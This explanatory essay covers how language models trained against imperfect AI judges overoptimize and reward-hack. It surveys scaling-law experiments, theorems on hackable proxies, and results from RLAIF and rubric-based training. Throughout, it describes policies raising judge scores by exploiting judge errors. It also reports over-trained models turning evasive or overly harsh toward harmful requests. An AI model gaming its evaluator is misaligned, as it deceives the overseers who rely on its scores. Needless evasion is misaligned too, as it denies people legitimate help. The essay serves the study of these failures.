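# Whether training AI systems against imperfect AI judges degrades gracefully

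## How a model is trained against an AI judge, and what degradation means

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), they come from another AI model's judgments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as the same optimization problem with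 different evaluators.

AI judges are cheap to run, and they can score essays or advice, which conventional programs can't check. They also make mistakes, and researchers disagree about how those mistakes affect the model being trained. A judge that is occasionally wrong might produce a model that is only slightly worse than it could have been. Or training might reinforce the few bad answers that the judge scores highly, until the model gives hardly any others.

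### One round of training

The model being trained is usually called the *policy*, because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The *judge* is the model that scores those answers. It may be a reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a single number, or an ordinary language model instructed to grade. The grading often follows a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that the judge marks one by one.

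In each round, the training program picks a prompt and the policy writes several answers, say eight, which differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. The judge scores all eight. The program compares each score with the average for that prompt, then adjusts the policy's weights so that answers above the average become slightly more likely and answers below it slightly less likely, with a larger adjustment for a larger gap. The adjusted policy then answers the next prompt. The details vary by algorithm; PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard choice in early RLHF, estimates the average with a separate network, while the newer GRPO calculates it from the group of answers.

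Training never checks the judge's scores against the truth, so a wrong answer with a high score is reinforced just as strongly as a right answer with the same score. The text being graded also changes during training, because the judge grades only what the current policy writes. After enough rounds, that can be text the original policy almost never produced.

Much of the vocabulary for the gap between a judge's score and the truth comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The *proxy reward* is the training judge's score, which the policy learns to raise. The *gold reward* is whatever the experimenters treat as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model because human labels cost too much, while experiments on mathematics usually use the known correct answer. The choice matters because a gold reward that is itself a model can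 share the training judge's mistakes.

*Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. It results from *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimized policy scores higher even on new prompts, but the score doesn't accurately measure how well it does the task.

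### How far the policy has moved

To plot gold reward against the amount of optimization, researchers commonly measure that amount by the *KL divergence* between the trained policy and the starting policy. For each answer the trained policy writes, the ratio of interest is its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's answers, in units called nats. If the trained policy always gives one particular answer that the starting policy gave one time in a hundred, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

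The simplest way to optimize against a judge is *best-of-n* selection, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The textbook formula for the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further nat therefore requires nearly three times as many samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. The bound is close to exact when every possible answer is rare, as with long texts, but it can be far off when the same answer comes up often. The paper gives the example of a fair coin with heads as the better outcome. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns heads nearly always, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while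 the formula grows without limit.

Training that does change the weights usually includes a *KL penalty*. The program maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets how expensive it is to move away from the start. This problem has an exact solution, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show. The best policy is the starting policy reweighted:

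new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(t × reward), with t = 1/β.

If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exp(0.1 t). At t = 0 the probabilities are unchanged. As t grows, probability shifts towards the top-scored answers, and with no penalty the optimum puts all of it on them. The formula depends only on an answer's starting probability and its score, so correctness matters only as far as the score reflects it.

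Real training follows this ideal loosely. Algorithms like PPO and GRPO optimize surrogates for the penalized objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a reason to expect a departure from the ideal when the penalty is weak: a neural network can more easily concentrate its probability on a few accepted answers than reproduce the ideal spread over all of them. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does for a comparable effect, so 5 nats under one method is not equivalent to 5 nats under the other.

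### Three shapes of curve

A graph of gold reward against the amount of optimization can show a plateau or a collapse. A *plateau* is a range of optimization over which gold reward stays near its peak. A *collapse* is a fall in gold reward to or below the untrained policy's level. *Graceful degradation* means that small judge errors cause only small losses of gold reward, and that those losses grow slowly or not at all with further training.

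A curve can plateau for a long time and then collapse, so two people who look at different stretches of it can disagree about whether the judge was good enough without either misreading the data.

In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the starting policy answers a question correctly 50% of the time. Another 49% of its answers are plainly wrong, and the last 1% are wrong in a way that fools the judge. The judge's mean scores are 0.9 for correct answers, 0.1 for plainly wrong ones and 1.0 for those that fool it. If these scores are acceptance rates, the judge correctly classifies 89.1% of the starting policy's answers. We can now apply the reweighting formula with larger and larger t.

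| t | Correct answers | Fooling answers | Judge's mean score | KL divergence (nats) | Judge's accuracy on these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.51 | 0 | 89% |
| 6.6 | 95.8% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.7 | 87% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% | 0.91 | 0.8 | 78% |
| 30 | 71% | 29% | 0.93 | 1.2 | 64% |
| 40 | 48% | 52% | 0.95 | 2.0 | 43% |
| 60 | 11% | 89% | 0.99 | 3.8 | 10% |

Optimization first removes the plainly wrong answers, which score 0.8 below the correct ones, and the correct share rises quickly from 50% to a peak near 95.8% at t = 6.6. It plateaus above 93% from about t = 4 to t = 13. Meanwhile, the ratio of fooling answers to correct ones grows as exp(0.1 t), slowly at first. Fooling answers overtake correct ones at t = 39, where the correct share drops below its starting 50% and the collapse is complete. The judge's mean score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would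 think the model was still improving.

In the last column, the judge's accuracy falls from 89% to 10%, although no score in the table changes. The accuracy falls because the policy has moved to the answers the judge gets wrong.

Most of the judge's mistakes do no lasting harm here. Its error rate at the start is 10.9%, and 9.9 of those points come from occasional slips, in which it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and accepts a tenth of the plainly wrong ones. Over many rounds, it still accepts correct answers far more often than plainly wrong ones. The remaining point causes all the lasting harm, because it comes from errors on a kind of answer that the policy can learn to produce.

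Without the fooling answers, the policy starts at 50% correct and 50% plainly wrong. The judge's accuracy barely changes, from 89.1% to 90%, but the correct share now climbs towards 100% and never falls. If the fooling answers stay in but the judge scores them 0.9, the same as the correct ones, the correct share settles at 98%. This degradation is graceful because a small error causes a small, permanent loss. The collapse in the table happens only if the judge scores some wrong answers *higher* than the right ones.

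How soon fooling answers overtake correct ones also depends on how common they are at the start. If they are one in a million instead of one in a hundred, with plainly wrong answers taking their place, they overtake the correct ones near t = 131 instead of t = 39. At t = 60, this policy is still 99.9% correct, while the original was down to 11%. The crossing point is the logarithm of the starting ratio of correct to fooling answers, divided by the gap in their scores. Each tenfold cut in the fooling share therefore delays the crossing by about 23 units of t, and the ten-thousandfold cut in this example a little more than triples the time to reach it. Narrowing the score gap has a stronger effect, since halving it doubles that time.

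### Why the judge's accuracy does not settle the shape

Developers usually rate a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, often pairs in which one answer is known to be better. In the example, such a test would be nearly useless for predicting the end of the curve. A thousand of the starting policy's answers would almost certainly include none of the one-in-a-million kind, so the judges with and without that flaw would get the same score, even though training eventually leads to 0% correct answers with the flawed judge and 100% with the other.

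Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved a general version of this for questions where an answer is simply right or wrong. The proof uses the judge's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers the judge accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts as the acceptance threshold loosens. Light optimization, such as picking the better of two answers or rejecting only the worst, depends on how the judge scores most answers. Heavy optimization depends on the corner of the curve where only the very top scores are accepted. Results from one hardly constrain results from the other. Given any record of best-of-n results up to some n, if accuracy at the end of the record is below 100%, there are judges that match the record as closely as one likes but end at 0% correct as n grows further, and others that match it and end at 100%.

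According to the same work, best-of-n can get worse with more samples only if the judge's ROC curve is not concave, which means roughly that somewhere a higher score is weaker evidence of correctness than a lower one. The invented judge has this flaw at the very top of its score range. If its scores are fixed numbers, it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 98% of the time, yet best-of-n accuracy peaks at 93% with six samples and falls below 50% with 69.

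This theorem shows what is possible, but not how often real judges have a bad corner. The experiments of Dorner and colleagues show milder divergence. On one grade-school mathematics problem, several judges gave almost identical best-of-n results up to three samples and then diverged. Over the whole test set, a 4-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter judge gave equal results at low sample counts, with a clear gap at higher ones. All of these results concern selection without training, but another of their results connects selection to training. With a judge that only accepts or rejects, the optimal policy under a KL penalty approaches plain rejection sampling (redraw until the judge accepts) as the penalty goes to zero.

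Accuracy also depends on whose answers the test contains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges trained on different mixtures of data, with a stronger reward model as gold. One judge trained only on a public dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was about to train. Training against judges like this one worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. A judge that ordered every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together raised gold reward more slowly than less accurate judges with a wider spread.

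*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest comparison of benchmark scores with training results. Across 113 judges, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance on seven downstream benchmarks when the judge picked the best of 16 answers. When 17 judges were used for PPO training, the score mostly failed to predict how good the resulting policy was. Very weak judges produced weak policies, but judges scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. The exceptions were judges that started from a different model than the policy did (even a sibling that shared the same base model) or had learned from different prompts. With those judges, results dropped sharply. Malik and colleagues conclude that a judge's accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

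The similar results across decent judges are somewhat encouraging for training with imperfect ones. But Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each judge's runs, so the comparison doesn't show how the models performed after that point.

There are three views about what happens as a policy is optimized further against an AI judge. The first is that collapse is the default. Almost any fixed judge will prefer some wrong answers to right ones, and enough optimization will find them, which is why Lambert calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. The second is that real training stays in the range where the judge's errors do little harm, because developers stop in time or the penalty holds the policy back. The third is that the failures are already present but unseen, since a policy trained to score well with a judge can, as Wang and colleagues put it, "look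 good under evaluation" without doing what its developers wanted.

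## The case that optimizing a fixed judge ends in collapse

The argument for collapse is that developers fit a judge to a limited number of examples, so among the enormous number of possible answers, it will almost certainly score some above the best honest ones. If the judge then stays the same throughout training, nothing corrects those errors once the policy begins to exploit them. On this view, a run succeeds only if it ends before the exploitation goes too far. A more capable policy may make things worse, since it can write more kinds of answers, including more kinds that the judge overrates.

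### The rise and fall of gold reward

The classic evidence comes from the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues. Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family, already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and compared 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers. The experimenters trained smaller judges, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. The answer with the higher gold score was always labeled "better", so every label was correct by the gold standard, and whatever went wrong later came from what the judges failed to learn from those labels.

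They then optimized against each judge, with either PPO or best-of-n, and plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, two short formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the losses that eventually overtake them. The formulas came from trial and error, not theory, and the reinforcement learning one breaks down very close to d = 0. But the best-of-n formula, which the team settled on using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

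In both formulas, gold reward eventually falls without limit. The formulas also determine how fast it falls. The table, calculated from them, gives the share of the peak gain that remains as the policy moves past the peak.

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 3 | 46% | 78% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
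| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Overshooting the peak by a factor of two loses fairly little, and with best-of-n it's hard to overshoot by much more. If the peak were at n = 100, falling back to the starting level would take about five million samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning falls back to that level more easily. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so reaching 7.4 times the KL divergence takes only about 2.7 times as many steps. If both patterns held that far, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would be back at its starting level by about step 2,700.

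Larger judges and more training comparisons both raised gold reward, but the fitted curves still peaked. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every judge size, while β shrank smoothly as the judge grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable policy finds the judge's flaws sooner, though it comes from only two policy sizes.

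Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, the restraint that developers usually add. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. Its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping earlier, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments, so most of their curves show PPO without it.

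Ordinary random error would not produce these curves. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, picking high scores still raises true quality on average, but by less than the scores suggest. When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. For gold reward to fall, the noise must be of a different kind, such as heavy-tailed noise with rare but enormous errors, or the judge must become less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from the judge's training data. Gao and colleagues think this loss of accuracy is mainly responsible. They give the example that if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

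The same rise and fall can occur without a separate judge. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which adjust the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With loose KL limits, they often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula above also fitted these curves, about as well as a quadratic in d.

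This suggests the hump is common, but it adds only limited support to the argument about fixed judges. These methods never have a judge score the policy's new answers, so the policy can't be finding a judge's flaws by trial and error. The gold measure was itself a judge. With one of the three methods tested, the largest model showed little or no decline.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

Experiments on a few models can't show that a decline is unavoidable, so much of the case for collapse rests on theorems. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Neither policy has to be optimal, or even good.

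"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. A proxy can therefore sometimes leave something out safely, provided the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

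Once policies can act at random, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. Unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exist for a finite list of distinct policies, but a language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so it is closer to the case that includes all random policies.

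An invented example shows why the condition is so hard to meet. Three answers have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the judge scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.4. A policy that flips a coin between the best and worst answers averages 0.5 on both. Switching to the coin flip raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, so the judge is hackable even though it ranks the answers correctly.

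A judge is hackable if a harmful training step exists, even if training never takes it. A judge that ranks answers correctly but spaces their scores badly can therefore be hackable but harmless. Its top-scored answer is the best one, and under the reweighting formula for KL-penalized training, true reward never falls as the penalty weakens.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts behavior with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Yet they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", and the second claim doesn't follow from the first. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the unhackability standard too restrictive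 and defines hacking as doing better than a reference policy on the proxy but worse on the true reward. If the reference is the untrained policy, this definition is close to what collapse means for a training curve.

### Small flaws and missing criteria

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how small a flaw in a proxy can be and still lead to the worst outcome. Their simplest model has a finite set of outcomes, each with a true value between 0 and 1, and a proxy that is right about all but a small fraction of them. If no outcome has a true value of 1, a single error is enough, because a proxy that gives a 1 to the worst outcome will lead unlimited optimization to select it. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest score to the one that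 makes the trains crash.

If some outcomes deserve a perfect score, a bad outcome can at most tie with the perfect ones that the proxy scores correctly. When true values take at least three levels, optimization is guaranteed to end in disaster only if the proxy marks down every perfect outcome and also overrates a terrible one. This suggests that a judge is safer on tasks where many answers earn full marks, such as mathematics problems with a known result, than on essays, where a higher score is always possible. The training algorithm might still settle on a bad answer that ties with a perfect one. These theorems show only that a ruinous proxy with a tiny error rate exists, and a typical judge with the same error rate may make its mistakes where they do no harm.

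Leaving out something people value is a more systematic flaw. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Limited attention and screen space force trade-offs among the four. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, optimization increases them by reducing diversity and well-being. At first the gains are worth more than the losses. Later they are worth less, and total value ends up below its starting point. The same happened in their simulation when the proxy was any other pair of attributes.

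Their main theorem generalizes the example. If a fixed proxy omits at least one attribute, complete optimization of that proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. This holds for any optimization algorithm under two conditions. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical where returns diminish. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far.

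A rubric that rewards clarity and completeness but never mentions accuracy could fail in this way if it's easier to write a clear and complete answer when the facts don't matter. The loss would be limited, though, since an answer graded from 0 to 1 can't be worth less than 0. A learned judge also rarely ignores a criterion altogether. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth made a similar objection in a 2026 review, that the model covers only proxies that leave attributes out, not those that respond to every attribute in a simplified way. Cross and colleagues find that ruinous proxies can exist in that case too, under a further condition.

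Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the decline. If the optimizer leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, people can design the proxy so that every gain in it is a real gain. Or people can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, provided the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up.

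### Fixed objectives and catastrophe

A chatbot that has collapsed below its starting quality is a waste of money, but its developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Many people who worry about fixed objectives have a much worse outcome in mind. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines such an outcome using two reference points, both measured by the designer's true preferences.

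*Baseline value* is the value of what happens if no agent is deployed. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and has the shortest description as a computer program. They illustrate this second idea with Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks, and the result will almost certainly contain no houses or parks. Everything that people had built is gone, although nobody set out to make the world as horrible as possible. Performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

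V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

At η = 0, the agent is no better than having no agent, and at η = 1, it has undone all the benefits that separate the baseline from the orthogonal world. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline but barely moves along this scale. A language model that writes worthless essays also barely moves along it if people ignore them.

In a companion paper, the same three researchers proved a bound on how much a fixed objective must contain to be safe. They measure this by the *mutual information* between the proxy and the true reward, which is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. For an agent that maximizes the proxy to reach a chosen safety threshold, the bound is

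mutual information ≥ D ÷ attainability.

*Attainability* is the average chance, over the environments the designer considers possible, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The value used is the one for the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. One coin's success probability is the safety threshold, and the other's is roughly what the agent would achieve with an objective chosen without any knowledge of human preferences.

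Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designer can't know which. The proxy must then pick out a good outcome in every group. With a safety threshold of 0.5 and an ignorant objective worth 0.001, each pick takes about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits. In the paper's example of a coding agent, each outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and test logs, which might take terabytes to specify. The proxy might have to cover millions or billions of such futures.

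Two features of this theorem limit what it shows about AI judges. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about a similar one. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between groups. But judges learn by generalizing, and a short description such as "the code passes its tests" covers countless outcomes. The theorem also uses the ignorant objective as its reference point, which is awkward. Marklund and colleagues used a definition of this kind in an early version but now call it problematic, because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve. They replaced it with orthogonal value.

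The companion paper also contains a more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that maximizes λ times the proxy reward minus its KL divergence from a safe default, where λ is the optimization pressure. This is the familiar KL penalty in another form. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and positive λ yields more value than the default, as long as the equally sensible defaults differ in value. Limiting capability by the right amount can therefore produce valuable outcomes as well as avert catastrophe. But a developer can't learn from the theorem which λ is right, or whether the judge they already have is one of the proxies that work.

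### How far present training meets the conditions

All of these theorems concern a proxy that stays fixed. They differ in what else they assume.

| Theorem | Optimization assumed | Other main condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackability | Any amount | Policies can act at random | Some step raises the proxy and lowers true reward |
| Omitted attribute | Proxy driven to its maximum | Attributes compete, and an omitted one can fall very far | True reward falls below any chosen level |
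| Single error | Unlimited | The error is on the worst outcome, and no outcome is perfect | True reward falls to its minimum |
| Information bound | Exact maximum of the proxy | A vast number of outcomes, each hard to attain | True reward misses the safety threshold |

Only one of these theorems applies without extreme optimization, and it is also the only one that doesn't predict a bad result. The others describe an optimizer at or approaching the proxy's maximum, and present training stops well short of that. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. They also warned that better optimization can change behavior abruptly. In one case they cite, improved training taught a simulated running robot to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator. A distance from the maximum that is safe with one algorithm may therefore become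 unsafe when the algorithm changes.

Training comes closer to meeting the assumption of a fixed judge, at least within a single run, but developers can replace the judge between runs. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d among k successive judges would add β × d × log k to gold reward, though they didn't test this. By their calculation, ten judges would deliver about six times a single judge's peak gain at the distance where the single judge's gains have shrunk to zero. A gain that large is a reason to doubt the calculation's assumptions that α and β stay the same for each new judge and that the distances add up.

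Judge training fits the information bound least well on the bound's requirement of a vast outcome space. The number of possible answers is enormous, but a policy can write any of them at will, so for a single known prompt attainability is 1, and the requirement in the million-group example shrinks from 4 million bits to 4. It grows again with the number of different prompts, but only if nothing the judge learns from one prompt applies to the next. The bound applies more strongly to agents that act for a long time in surroundings their designers can't foresee. Even there, the paper that presents the bound notes that a model deployed with frozen weights isn't explicitly maximizing anything, and it leaves open whether the model might behave as if it were. The paper also describes most known cases of reward hacking as benign and says that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

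### An eventual fall and a sharp one

None of the theorems gives a rate, so "gold reward eventually falls" could mean a slow decline or a sudden drop. The fitted curves from 2022 show a slow decline. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari games and other environments in which true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one of those projects, researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and hacking occurred in five.

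The reweighting formula may explain both shapes. The invented judge scores fooling answers 0.1 above correct ones. If the starting policy gives fifty correct answers for every fooling one, fooling answers grow from 10% to 90% of the two kinds combined between t = 17 and t = 61. With the one-in-a-million version of the flaw, the same climb happens between t = 109 and t = 153. The climb takes equally long in both cases, but the plateau before it is more than six times as long with the rarer flaw, so the climb looks much more like a cliff on a graph of the whole run.

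A smooth average can also hide sharp drops. If the policy finds a different flaw on each prompt, and at a different time, gold reward averaged over thousands of prompts will decline gradually even though answer quality on each prompt falls abruptly. Gao and colleagues also expect that their fitted formulas may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge, which their own models were too weak to do.

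## The case that real training stays where judge errors cost little

Developers already train models on judges' scores, and the resulting models mostly get better. Someone who expects this to continue can accept every theorem about fixed proxies and still trust a run that stops early. On this view, a judge was good enough for a given amount of training if the model it trained improved on measures the judge had no part in, such as human raters' choices or questions with known answers.

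The practice will probably spread. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind expect judgments by language models to become "an increasingly important aspect of frontier RL training". One reason is that an agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too much for people to grade at the speed training requires.

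### Early results with human raters

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments. The team started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, even with harmful requests. It answered about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then criticized and rewrote its answers according to principles picked at random from a list of 16. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites and on ordinary helpful answers. This model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and a feedback model chose the less harmful answer in each pair, again using a randomly picked principle. The team then trained a separate judge on these choices and on about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

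Crowdworkers compared 24 snapshots of the models in live conversations, making about 18,400 choices between replies. They found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer a harmless answer that explained its objections over an evasive one. The human labels behind the rival model dated from a time when raters tended to reward evasion, so its judge probably rewarded evasion too. That model's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it became more and more evasive. So part of AI feedback's advantage was that a team can rewrite a principle much faster than it can collect new labels.

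AI feedback also caused failures. Over-trained models responded too harshly to harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and drew on all 16 principles instead of repeating one. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, its probabilities for every choice were close to 0% or 100%, so the team clamped them to between 40% and 60%. These changes seemed to work, though the team judged them mostly by reading samples.

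In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison at Google. They trained copies of a small model, PaLM 2 XS, with two kinds of judge, one that had learned from people's choices between answers and one that had learned from the choices of a larger model, PaLM 2 L. Three human raters assessed each of about 2,000 sets of answers. In the table, judge accuracy is how often the judge's choices matched human choices it hadn't seen. The last two columns show how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's or, for harmlessness, the share of answers raters considered harmless (64% for the starting model).

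| Task | Judge accuracy, AI labels | Judge accuracy, human labels | Policy result, AI labels | Policy result, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | 88% | 76% |

The judges trained on AI labels were less accurate on every task than those trained on human labels, but the policies trained with AI labels did about as well on two tasks and better on the third. When raters compared the two kinds of policy directly, they chose the one trained with AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues concluded that AI feedback is "a viable alternative to RLHF that does not depend on human annotation".

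Some of the improvement came from length. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and a statistical correction for length cut the 71% to 59% and the 73% to 61%. In helpful dialogue, the correction took off only two or three points.

An experiment with a much worse labeler may be the best early evidence that judge errors can do little harm. The labeler, PaLM 2 XS, was the same size as the policy and agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs. In 56% of cases, it chose the same position again after the two summaries switched places. A policy trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time. After the length correction, the figure was 59%, the same as with the large labeler.

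A judge's preference for whichever answer comes first is a large error, but the policy can't exploit it because the policy doesn't control the order. The experimenters also averaged the labels over both orders, and the resulting judge scored one answer at a time.

In another version, PaLM 2 XS scored each answer directly from 1 to 10, without a separate reward model. The trained policy won 74% of comparisons with the starting model on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. For helpful dialogue, the judge was also the starting model, so the model improved by training on its own scores.

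### Judges in current training

AI feedback began with choices between pairs of answers, according to Lambert, and has more recently spread to rubric-based rewards for tasks without a checkable answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such rewards in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, based on a reference answer. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric required the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and gave less weight to explaining why the full calculated dose would be unsafe.

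The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o mini graded them. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with training on ratings the same judge gave without a rubric.

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, the rubric improved scores by up to a relative 31%. But GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and this test, so the test scores could reflect the same mistakes. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, the relative gain was up to 7%, which would raise an accuracy of 35% to about 37.5%. The difference between the two gains doesn't measure hacking, because the tests covered different subjects and the team trained a separate policy for each. The GPQA result is better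 evidence for the optimistic view, because a multiple-choice test gives no credit for an argument that merely impresses the judge.

The judge's size made little difference. When the team trained policies with judges of several sizes, final scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and from 0.220 to 0.254 without. Malik and colleagues similarly found that decent judges of quite different accuracy produce about equally good policies.

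*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes judge-based training on a far larger scale, with the biggest model having 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming. Where answers are easy to check, rules or test cases can supply the reward. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output only a number with rubrics and a generative judge, which can reason in text about an answer. The policy itself serves as the judge, and DeepSeek also trained it to judge well, which required only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek then trained a single final model to imitate the specialists' outputs.

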